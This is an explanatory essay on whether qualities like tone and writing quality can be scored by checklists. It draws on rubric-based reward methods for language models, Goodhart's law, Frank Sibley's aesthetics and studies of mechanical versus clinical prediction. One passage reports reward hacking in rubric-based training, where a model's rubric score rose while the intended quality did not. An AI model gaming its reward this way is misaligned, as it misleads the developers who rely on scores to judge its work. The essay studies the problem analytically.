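# Whether tone, empathy and writing quality can be reduced to checklist items

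## What it means to reduce a quality to a checklist

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics, and the companies that build large language models now use them to grade the models' responses and to train the models. Here each criterion is often a small yes-or-no question, and a program adds up the answers. Some qualities are easy to check this way, such as whether a reply stays under 200 words. It is much less clear whether a list of such questions can capture warmth, tact or good prose.

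A four-item rubric for a condolence message might require it to express sympathy, acknowledge the reader's grief, name the person who died, and offer help. This message to a friend whose mother, Ruth, died last week passes all four items: "I am so sorry for the loss of Ruth. I know this must be a very painful time. Please let me know if there is anything I can do." Another message could say: "I keep thinking of Ruth's kitchen and how nobody got out of it hungry. I'm leaving dinner on your step on Thursday. No need to answer this." It names Ruth and offers help but has no words of sympathy and doesn't mention grief, so it passes only two items, even though most people would probably rather receive it.

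Doctors have used checklists of this kind to write condolence letters. *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2016) describes the plan for a trial in which French intensive-care physicians handwrote a letter to a relative of a patient who had died. Each letter had to recognize the death and name the patient, say something about the patient, recognize the family member, offer help and express sympathy. The published advice behind the list also recommended a "personal touch", which is much harder to turn into a yes-or-no item.

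### Why AI developers use rubrics

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each response receives a numerical reward and training shifts the model toward responses that score higher. In mathematics and programming, a computer can work out the reward by checking the answer or running tests. A condolence message can't be checked this way. One substitute is a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

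Another substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses or gives each one a score from 1 to 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that these scores changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. Responses that people had chosen often scored above 8, and the ones they had rejected scored only slightly lower. A score alone also doesn't show a developer what to fix. A rubric breaks the judgment into questions that a judge can answer separately and a person can inspect.

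*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by how finely they divide the work. A holistic rating is one overall score or preference. Analytic ratings are separate scores for named aspects, such as organization and tone. An atomic criterion checks one thing and allows only a yes or no answer. Many educators would call a list of atomic criteria a checklist and keep "rubric" for criteria that come with descriptions of weaker and stronger work. AI researchers use "rubric" for both.

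Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, using a good answer to the same prompt as a reference. Each criterion in *Rubricon* (2026) has a requirement that is easy to judge as pass or fail and a label for its importance.

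Checklist items differ in how far they break a quality down. *RubricHub* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify, such as word count, from "semantic" ones, such as tone, which need an LLM judge. A developer can write "the tone is warm" as a yes-or-no item, but whoever answers it still has to make an overall judgment of warmth, because the item doesn't divide that judgment into smaller ones.

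### From verdicts to a score

Someone also has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns the verdicts into one number. The usual choice is a normalized weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response passes item i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps S between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between prompts with long and short lists. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the formula to rank responses, select training examples and supply rewards, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses it as a training reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole list to a judge that weighs the items itself and returns a single overall mark.

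In their weighted version an "essential" item counts 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. (A "pitfall" to avoid counts 0.9.) With one plausible assignment of those weights, the condolence messages come out like this:

| Item | Weight | Formulaic message | Kitchen message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges grief | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the person who died | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
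| Offers help | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| S | | 2.7 / 2.7 = 1.00 | 1.0 / 2.7 = 0.37 |

Suppose the formulaic message calls Ruth "Rose". It fails one item but still scores 2.0 / 2.7 = 0.74, twice the kitchen message's score. Adding up points allows compensation, in which points on easy criteria make up for failure on an important one. Requiring every item to hold would give the "Rose" message zero, but the kitchen message would also get zero.

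Changing the weights cannot put the kitchen message ahead, because the formulaic one passes every item and so scores 1 under any set of positive weights. Adding items can change the order. If "recalls something particular about Ruth" and "offers help that the friend can accept without replying" are added, each with a weight of 1.0, the kitchen message scores 3.0 / 4.7 = 0.64 and the formulaic one scores 2.7 / 4.7 = 0.57. One pair of messages ranked wrongly is therefore weak evidence against checklists in general. However, the two new items come from looking at these two messages, and the next pair may call for different ones. The philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of features is ever enough for aesthetic qualities.

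### Three claims

People who think that a quality reduces to a checklist may mean any of three things. The definition claim is that having the quality means nothing more than satisfying the items. The prediction claim is that, across the responses that people or models ordinarily write, the sum of the item scores tends to rise and fall with people's overall ratings. The optimization claim is that the sum remains a good guide to quality after someone starts writing, selecting or training for a high sum.

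A checklist can define a quality correctly and still predict people's ratings of it badly. A dish is safe for a guest with allergies to nuts and milk if it contains neither, so a checklist of two items defines safety for that guest. Diners who taste the dish and rate how safe it seems may miss a spoonful of milk powder, and the checklist will then predict their ratings badly. A checklist can also predict a quality without defining it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height. Tall players tend to be better, though nobody thinks that being good at basketball means being tall.

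A score that predicts quality well tends to stop doing so when people make it their target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose, as in an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), that longer answers tend to be better because informative writers have more to say. Length then predicts quality quite well, but selecting for it produces longer answers with no more information. *Embedded Agency* describes another way this can happen, in which heavy optimization leads to cases unlike any in which the correlation held. A checklist that reliably identifies the better of ordinary condolence letters may fail to do so for letters written to pass it.

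How much damage maximizing a measure does depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are very rare and pushing M up does little harm. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the highest values of M belong mostly to cases with huge errors. Among those cases M and G are negatively correlated, and maximizing M damages G. A checklist score cannot go above 1, so the result applies to checklists only loosely, but it does rule out a general answer about how much harm maximizing a measure does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a "benign" case in which the measure stops tracking the goal, with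 their correlation fading to zero as the measure rises, yet the goal still reaches its maximum.

The harmful kind does occur with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that after a model was trained on rubric scores, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. This is called reward hacking, where the training score rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls.

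### When features interact

A weighted sum gives each item the same value whatever else the response contains. Often that is wrong. Take a company's reply to a customer whose parcel came late, with two possible features, an apology and an explanation, and some invented reader ratings on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Reply contains | Rating | Sum fitted to the first three rows | Best sum for all four rows |
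|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Apology only | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Explanation only | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 2.75 |

In the first three rows, each feature adds one point to a base of 3, so the sum predicts 5 for a reply with both features. Readers give it 2, perhaps because an explanation next to an apology sounds like an excuse. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present. Refitting the sum to all four rows (by least squares, with equal weight on each) gives both features a weight of −0.5. The sum then predicts the highest score for the reply with neither feature, although either feature alone improves a reply.

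Adding the item "contains both an apology and an explanation", with a weight of −3, changes the prediction for the last row to 3 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 2, so all four ratings now fit exactly. An interaction between features therefore does not by itself prove that a quality is irreducible. With enough items for pairs, triples and larger groups of features, a sum can reproduce any table of ratings.

A checklist of n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ possible combinations, and each could in principle have its own rating. The rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' work have 7 to 20 items, which allows between 128 and 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody will collect ratings for a million combinations, and a formula with a separate adjustment for each would only record the overall ratings. A checklist is useful to the extent that a few interactions between features are enough to account for those ratings, and this has to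 be tested for each quality.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of current rubrics. Simply adding up the scores treats every criterion as independent, but a response should get less credit for using evidence, for example, when its facts are wrong. Their method reduces an item's credit when a prerequisite fails. It does not cover the late parcel example, where the presence of each feature spoils the other.

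### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings agree. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. For tests of language models, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes validity as how much evidence a score gives for claims about the thing of interest. The French condolence trial illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. *When written words are not helpful…*, a review from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, reports that all the letters contained the five elements. Relatives who received one were no less anxious or depressed after a month than those who did not, and after six months they had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. The reviewer suggests that the letter may have been an unwelcome reminder. Since the trial compared a letter with no letter, it cannot show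 whether a better letter would have consoled anyone. But two assessors could have agreed perfectly that all five elements were there without learning whether the letters consoled the relatives.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found the same gap with 12 language models that scored 2,377 student essays. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

Three statistics for agreement come up repeatedly in this field:

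- A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and tells how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant differences: on Brazilian exam essays with a 1,000-point scale, Sunkavalli's judges all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart.
- Kendall's tau compares rankings. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so that, without ties, 0.56 means agreement on 78% of pairs. That was Sunkavalli's figure for how well the order of the judges by harshness survived a rewording of the English rubric.
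- A weighted kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves, with larger disagreements counting for more. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression tends to color the scores for separate aspects, complicates all such comparisons. For example, an essay with a charming opening also gets good marks for organization. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's work of 1920, and both it and *Autorubric* (2026) have the judge take one criterion at a time to limit the effect. In Sunkavalli's test, scoring each aspect in a separate request cut the effect by half. The halo effect is a particular problem for the prediction claim because if a rater who already likes a message ticks its items generously, the total will match the overall rating even when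 the items explain very little of it. A high correlation is better evidence when the item verdicts and the overall ratings come from different raters.

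## Frank Sibley's argument that no list of features is enough

When a checklist ranks two condolence messages wrongly, its writer can always add an item. But Frank Sibley, a philosopher who trained at Oxford after the Second World War, argued in an article that for some qualities no number of items would be enough. Peter Kivy (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Sibley, Frank (1923–1996)*, credits the article with reviving the philosophy of art in the English-speaking world. The article also drew many replies, including one from Kivy.

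In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) distinguishes two kinds of remark. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has a great many characters, or that a painting is mostly blue and green. A person also needs what Sibley calls taste to tell that a poem is tightly knit, or that an episode in a novel strikes a false note. Taste here means an ability to notice things, not personal liking. Sibley calls a word "aesthetic" if people need taste to apply it, and his examples include "unified", "delicate", "moving", "trite" and "sentimental". People use such words about faces, gardens and furniture as well as art.

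People asked why a vase is delicate often mention features anyone can see, such as its pastel shades and curving lines. Sibley agrees that these features make the vase delicate and that it is reasonable to ask for them. But he denies that they are conditions for using the word "delicate" in any of the ways that other words have conditions.

### What conditions do for other words

"Square" has the strictest conditions, since four equal sides and four right angles are each necessary and together sufficient. "Intelligent" has looser conditions, because nobody has to be good at chess to be intelligent, and the list of relevant abilities has no end. But being good at chess can only count in favor of someone's intelligence, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent.

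The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had described another group of concepts, which he called defeasible. An offer and an acceptance make a valid contract unless something defeats it, such as fraud, duress or lunacy. Because the list of possible defeaters is open-ended, nobody can state a complete set of sufficient conditions. But a lawyer who knows that no defeater is present can conclude from the offer and acceptance that the contract is valid.

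Sibley argues that no list of features is enough to establish that something is delicate. Someone may learn that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, with no sharp angles or heavy parts, and still sensibly wonder whether it is delicate. One reason is that paleness, slimness and lightness are typical of delicate things but equally typical of insipid or anaemic ones. Another is that the same feature can have opposite effects in different works, as when a regular meter gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous. Sibley adds that a failed painting in the manner of Degas may share more visible features with a successful one than either shares with a good Fragonard.

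Sibley's one concession is that features can rule a quality out. If a painting consists only of a bar or two of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground, it can't be garish. A painting that is only mostly pale, however, may still be garish. A checklist for an aesthetic quality could therefore include items that a work must pass to have the quality, but passing them all would not establish that it does.

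Sibley's argument may not cover every aspect of tone. "Moving", "trite" and "sentimental" are on his list of aesthetic words, so the argument applies to whether a condolence letter is moving. But he suggests that "discourteous" works like "intelligent", a word that does apply once enough of the relevant features are present. Tact may belong in the same group. That would not make tact easy to score, because Sibley says that even for these words it may be impossible to state how many features are enough, or in which combinations. People have to judge new cases by comparing them with clear ones.

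### Dependence without a rule

A vase's delicacy can depend on its visible features even if no rule leads from those features to delicacy. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, which means that two things cannot differ in an aesthetic quality unless they also differ in some non-aesthetic way. If one of two vases is delicate and the other isn't, they must also differ in something else, such as their shape or color.

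Sibley's *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001, first published in 1965) describes two ways in which a work's aesthetic character depends on its non-aesthetic features. The work's particular character results from all its relevant features together, since a small change to any of them might alter it. Critics also single out a few features as mainly responsible for that character, because changing those would make the most difference.

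Because delicacy supervenes on an object's other features, a complete description of one delicate vase gives us a true rule: anything that fits the description is also delicate. But the rule covers only exact duplicates, so it doesn't tell us whether a vase one shade paler is delicate, and nobody could have learned it without first seeing that the original vase was. Writing a separate rule for every possible vase would only record people's judgments, as would giving a separate rating to every combination of checklist items. A useful rule has to identify something less than the complete description that delicate vases share and other vases lack.

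Sibley denies that any list of features is sufficient, and he says the obstacle is neither a lack of words nor complexity. Even if people had names or samples for every shade and curve, the same color that makes one picture delicate could spoil another. His examples don't fully support his conclusion. They show that no single color always helps, but not that a formula would fail if it took account of the color and everything around it. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, defends the more modest claim that people's present powers of description and theory fall short for some qualities of extraordinary works. If that is the obstacle, better descriptions could reduce it.

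Arnold Isenberg's "Critical Communication" (1949) had offered an explanation of why critics spend so much time on features if features prove nothing. He thought that a critic who mentions a feature is giving "directions for perceiving". When a critic praises a painting and mentions the wavelike contour that a group of figures makes, the remark helps viewers to group the figures as the critic does, and they may then see what the critic saw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) explains, Isenberg thought the remark could not be an argument for the praise, because it would need the hidden premise that any painting with such a contour is better for it, and nobody accepts that premise.

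Sibley similarly describes critics as pointing to flecks of color, using metaphors, asking how flat the picture would fall if a patch of yellow were lighter and further to the right, repeating themselves, and waving their arms. Any of these methods may work for one viewer and not for another. On this view, a list of features can be a good guide to looking at a picture but would be a poor way to score it.

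### The same feature in different surroundings

G. E. Moore had already stated a general principle of organic unities in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Under this principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, or even be in proportion to it. For example, Moore thought that wickedness and pain are both bad, but that wickedness together with the pain of punishment could be less bad than wickedness alone.

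With invented numbers, let the wickedness be worth −10 and the pain −4. They add up to −14. If the whole is worth only −8, the combination must contribute +6 of its own:

value of the whole = sum of the values of the parts + value of the combination

−8 = (−10 − 4) + 6

For Moore, the parts keep their own values in every setting, and the extra term accounts for the difference between their sum and the value of the whole. The added item for the late-parcel replies has the same function, so organic unity is an objection only to a plain sum. Sibley's regular meter is harder to fit into a formula, because it seems to have no fixed value of its own. A formula could still include it, but would have to rely mostly on the terms for combinations.

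Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues that a feature may also have no fixed effect because its effect can depend on things outside the work. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*. Some are molded like rolling hills and others like jagged mountains. Picasso's own picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. People who know it as a painting find it violent and dynamic, but Walton thinks the other society would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps serene.

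The Futility Closet blog post *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints Walton's explanation. Viewers of paintings take flatness for granted and attend to the patches of color. Viewers of guernicas would take the colors for granted and be struck by the flatness. In Walton's terms, flatness is a standard feature of paintings, one of the features that make something a painting, while the colors are variable, meaning they don't affect whether it is one. A contra-standard feature, such as a solid object sticking out of the canvas, tends to exclude a work from the category. How a work strikes people depends on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard for them.

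Walton holds that *Guernica* really is violent, because it has the qualities people perceive in it when they perceive it correctly, as a painting. Painting is a correct category because Picasso meant to make a painting and his society had an established practice of painting. But nobody can discover those facts by looking at the canvas. Two objects that look exactly alike could differ aesthetically because of their histories, so aesthetic qualities must depend partly on features that are not in the object.

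About fifty years later, in *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton largely accepted extending the theory to literature. Readers can experience a text as a detective story or as something in Hemingway's style, and the category affects what they notice. Short, plain sentences would hardly stand out in an imitation of Hemingway but might seem abrupt in a eulogy. Similarly, a two-line message of sympathy may be ordinary as a text message but curt as a letter. Separate checklists for letters and text messages can solve part of this problem, provided it is clear which category a piece of writing belongs to.

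### Attacks on the distinction

Sibley's argument depends on a distinction between aesthetic and non-aesthetic terms, and in 1973 the philosopher Ted Cohen denied that Sibley had found one. He objected that people can often apply Sibley's aesthetic terms without special sensitivity. Shown a smooth curve and a jagged scrawl, for example, anyone with normal eyesight can say which is graceful. If the same word sometimes requires special sensitivity and sometimes doesn't, nobody can sort the vocabulary into two groups and then say how the groups are related. Eaton (1998), in *Aesthetic concepts*, notes that other philosophers have also denied an essential difference between aesthetic concepts and other concepts.

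Sibley had noticed cases of this kind but considered them marginal. People may call glassware more delicate the thinner it is, and a description of a face with one red and rheumy eye, the other eye missing, a wart-covered nose and a twisted mouth may leave no doubt that it is ugly. He also described a gradual passage from "bright colors" to "gay", and from there to judgments that demand real sensitivity, which makes it hard to insist on a sharp line.

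Kivy's *Speaking of Art*, also from 1973, argued against Sibley that some aesthetic terms, including "unified" as applied to music, do have conditions for their use. If all the themes of a movement develop from a single motif, for instance, that seems to count toward its unity much as playing chess well counts toward intelligence.

Cohen and Kivy seriously weaken Sibley's thesis as a general claim about all aesthetic terms, but neither gives sufficient conditions for "delicate" or "moving". Terms probably differ, with a list of features coming closer to settling whether an essay is unified than whether it is moving.

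### General reasons for calling a work good

Someone who can tell that a play is comic or unified must still judge whether it is good. Monroe Beardsley, the leading defender of general criteria, thought that this judgment rests on reasons that apply to all works. In his view, a reason that applied to only one work would hardly be a reason. In *Tastes Can Be Disputed*, he compares an argument about art to one about a Supreme Court decision, in which each side gives reasons and questions whether the other side's are true, relevant and compelling.

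Beardsley's basic criteria were unity, complexity and intensity. In *On the generality of critical reasons* (1962), he defines a primary criterion as one where an increase always makes a work better, as long as the other primary criteria don't decrease. A secondary criterion raises a primary one only when certain other properties are present. These definitions deal with the obvious counterexamples, such as a joke that ruins one tragedy and improves another. Jokes are secondary, and their effect on unity or intensity explains both cases.

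Sibley moved closer to this position in "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his discussion, it makes sense to say simply that a work is good because it is comical, but not, without more explanation, that it is good because it is yellow or lasts twelve minutes. Grace, balance and comedy thus count toward merit, other things being equal. Comic scenes can still make a particular work worse, and Sibley knew of no mechanical procedure for telling whether they do.

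This is a real concession, but it doesn't show how to derive a verdict from neutral features. "Unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. A critic who asks whether a story is unified, complex and intense has divided one large judgment into smaller ones, and each may still require taste, as the checklist item "the tone is warm" does.

The criteria are also hard to combine. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even in works of the same category, which leaves no rational basis for ranking the works. If so, nothing could justify giving unity twice the weight of intensity. But people do rank works, and a set of weights could describe how they trade one quality against another even if nothing justifies the trade.

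The more recent debate is about whether reasons need principles. Strahovnik sets out three statements that are each plausible but cannot all be true: people give reasons for their judgments of art, reasons are general and so depend on principles, and there are no principles of aesthetic evaluation. Beardsley rejects the third. Particularists, who draw on Jonathan Dancy's work in ethics, can reject the second. Dancy is a holist about reasons, meaning he thinks the same consideration can be a reason in favor in one case and a reason against in another.

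Philosophers have read Sibley both as a generalist and as a particularist. Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, separates whether there are principles from whether a reason has the same force in every case. A reply, *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All* (2011), grants that Sibley shares many of Dancy's views but denies that this clearly makes him a particularist. Sibley's position on comedy fits neither label neatly, because he holds that comedy normally counts in favor of a work but can also count against one.

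Two other proposals keep principles but weaken them. Stephen Davies limits each principle to a type of work, so that a feature may improve Hollywood Westerns without improving romantic symphonies. John Bender treats principles as statements of tendency, which say that works with a certain property tend to be better for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davies's narrower principles may still have counterexamples, though fewer. A single counterexample can't refute Bender's principles, but critics don't seem to reason from them, since calling a painting "probably good" suggests that the speaker hasn't seen it.

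### Proof and prediction

Sibley's thesis, as Kivy quotes it, is that no set of features will "beyond question logically justify or warrant" an aesthetic term. If that is right, the definition claim fails for these terms. The prediction claim needs much less than a logical guarantee, because someone who predicts other people's ratings only wants to be able to say "probably good".

A list of features can predict a judgment fairly well without being sufficient for it. Suppose a collection has 200 vases, half of them pale, thin and curving. People call 90 of those 100 delicate, along with 15 of the other 100. The rule "pale, thin and curving means delicate" then gives the right answer for 90 + 85 = 175 vases, or 87.5%. The ten exceptions in the first group show that the features are not sufficient, and the fifteen in the second show that they are not necessary. Sibley's argument requires only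 that exceptions be possible, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides the lack by working out rules from careful observation. The man "might frequently say the right things", but he has guessed that a vase is delicate rather than seen it, and Sibley thinks he hasn't begun to grasp what delicacy is. Even if that is true, the man's predictions could still be good. Sibley also says the man might as easily have been wrong as right, but nothing in the argument about conditions supports that, and it is hard to reconcile with the man's frequent success.

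The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, that a principle critics learn from observation can be no sounder than the observations behind it. This overlooks random error. If individual judgments of a vase's delicacy vary with mood or lighting, a rule fitted to several hundred of them averages out some of the variation, though not the errors that everyone shares. The rule may then predict what most people would say about the next vase better than one person's fresh impression does.

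Sibley warned that a slight change in an object could at any time ruin the man's calculations. The problem is more serious once someone starts making vases to fit the rule. Most of the pale, thin and curving vases in the collection may have come from potters who could see delicacy for themselves and chose those features to achieve it. A potter who knew only the rule could satisfy it every time and still keep making insipid vases.

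## Selection interviews, where adding up scores beat overall impressions

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether a simple rule predicts better than a person's overall impression, mostly with students, job applicants and soldiers. These people later receive grades or performance ratings, so researchers can check both predictions against the same outcome. The results are the strongest evidence for breaking a judgment into parts and adding up the scores.

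### The Israeli army's recruit interview

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant with a bachelor's degree in psychology, to design a new interview for recruits. In the old interview, as *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Kahneman, 2011) describes it, a young draftee talked with a recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression of how well the recruit would do. Follow-up evaluations had found these impressions almost useless for predicting success.

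Kahneman told the interviewers to score six traits instead. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a 2019 MIT Sloan Management Review article that Kahneman co-wrote, lists them as sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and "masculine pride". For each trait, the interviewers asked factual questions, such as how many jobs the recruit had held or how often he saw friends. They scored each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, which Kahneman hoped would limit the halo effect. A formula then combined the scores. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving one overall score from 1 to 5.

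The army tried this on several hundred recruits and a few months later collected evaluations from their commanding officers. The sum of the six scores predicted the evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. The two together predicted best, and Kahneman's final formula gave them equal weight.

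Kahneman changed the questions as well as the scoring, so the improvement over the old interview doesn't show that adding up scores was responsible. Comparing the sum with the closed-eyes score is fairer because both came from the same conversation, and the two did equally well. The trial is therefore better evidence for gathering facts and scoring traits separately than for adding up the scores at the end. The traits were also much broader than atomic criteria, and interviewers still needed some judgment to turn answers about friends into a sociability score.

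That judgment may not have added much. *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview* (Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar, 1982) found that a questionnaire predicted Israeli soldiers' performance in basic training about as well as the army's interview did.

### Meehl's comparison

Kahneman took the idea of a formula from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the psychologist Paul Meehl. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

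Meehl's book reviewed 20 studies. In a typical one, 14 counselors predicted first-year students' grades after a 45-minute interview with each student. They also had the student's high school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the high school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counselors.

Later studies mostly found the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that mechanical predictions about health and behavior were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote, in a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that at most 5% of the studies favored the clinician. Many comparisons were therefore close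 to a tie, which Kahneman counts as a win for the formula because it costs less to use.

### Dawes and equal weights

Statisticians usually choose weights by regression, which finds the ones that best fit a set of past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls the result a proper linear model. A model is improper if its weights come from somewhere else, such as a guess, or if they are all equal. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared both kinds with human judges, using these correlations between predictions and outcomes:

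| Outcome | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

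Equal weights did better than the average judge every time, and better than regression in three of the four comparisons. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis, only five individually did better than equal weights, and none did better than the proper model.

Researchers built the imitating formulas by fitting weights to a judge's own predictions, and the formulas predicted better than the judges they imitated. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, keeping only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. On average, these did about as well as the imitating formulas.

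An example with invented numbers shows why the exact weights matter so little. An employer has three scores for each applicant: a writing test score, an average rating from referees and an interview score. Because the scales differ, the employer standardizes each score by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the averages are 70, 3.5 and 6, and the standard deviations are 10, 0.5 and 2.

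| Applicant | Test | References | Interview | Standardized scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 3.0 | 5 | +1.0, −1.0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 65 | 4.0 | 9 | −0.5, +1.0, +1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 70 | 3.75 | 7 | 0, +0.5, +0.5 | 1.0 |

With unit weights, meaning each standardized score counts once, B comes first, then C, then A. Doubling the weight of any one cue doesn't change that order, but getting a cue's direction wrong can. If the employer subtracts the references instead of adding them, A comes first with 1.5 and the other two fall to 0. A would also come first if the scores weren't standardized, because the test has the biggest numbers.

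Equal weights have another advantage when data are scarce. Dawes reports that regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. By that estimate, a 20-item rubric would need 300 to 400 rated responses.

### Why adding works

Adding up scores works better partly because it is consistent. Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same chest X-ray twice, whereas a formula always produces the same result from the same information. A formula that imitates a judge can therefore predict better than the judge, because it applies the judge's general policy without the variation from case to case.

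Research comparing judges with formulas has found that the things judges notice and a sum misses add little or nothing to the accuracy of predictions, so they don't make up for the judges' inconsistency. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find into an overall judgment.

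The other reason is that a higher value on each cue predicts a better outcome whatever the other cues are. Dawes calls such cues conditionally monotone. They can still interact. In the ellipse experiment, researchers scored each ellipse on size, eccentricity and grayness, multiplied the scores in pairs and added the three products, so the effect of size depended on the other two features. A plain sum of the scores still correlated 0.97 with the result, because more of any feature always raised it. A sum would be seriously wrong if an interaction reversed the direction of a cue's effect.

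### The evidence from hiring and admissions

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. As far as possible, they compared experts with formulas that used the same information. Where the match was imperfect, the experts usually had more. The average correlations with later outcomes were:

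| Outcome | Mechanical | Mechanical, strictest estimate | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strictest estimate allows for weights predicting less well in a new group than in the group they were fitted to. On that estimate, the formula's advantage disappears for advancement and for the other academic outcomes, though holistic judgment never does better on average. The result for training rests on only two samples, totaling 188 people. In one sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted achievement better than the formula did (0.74 against 0.54).

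The gap between formulas and experts in predicting job performance is large and remains after the correction. Squaring the correlations shows that formulas account for about 19% of the variation in job performance and experts for about 8%, so both leave most of it unexplained.

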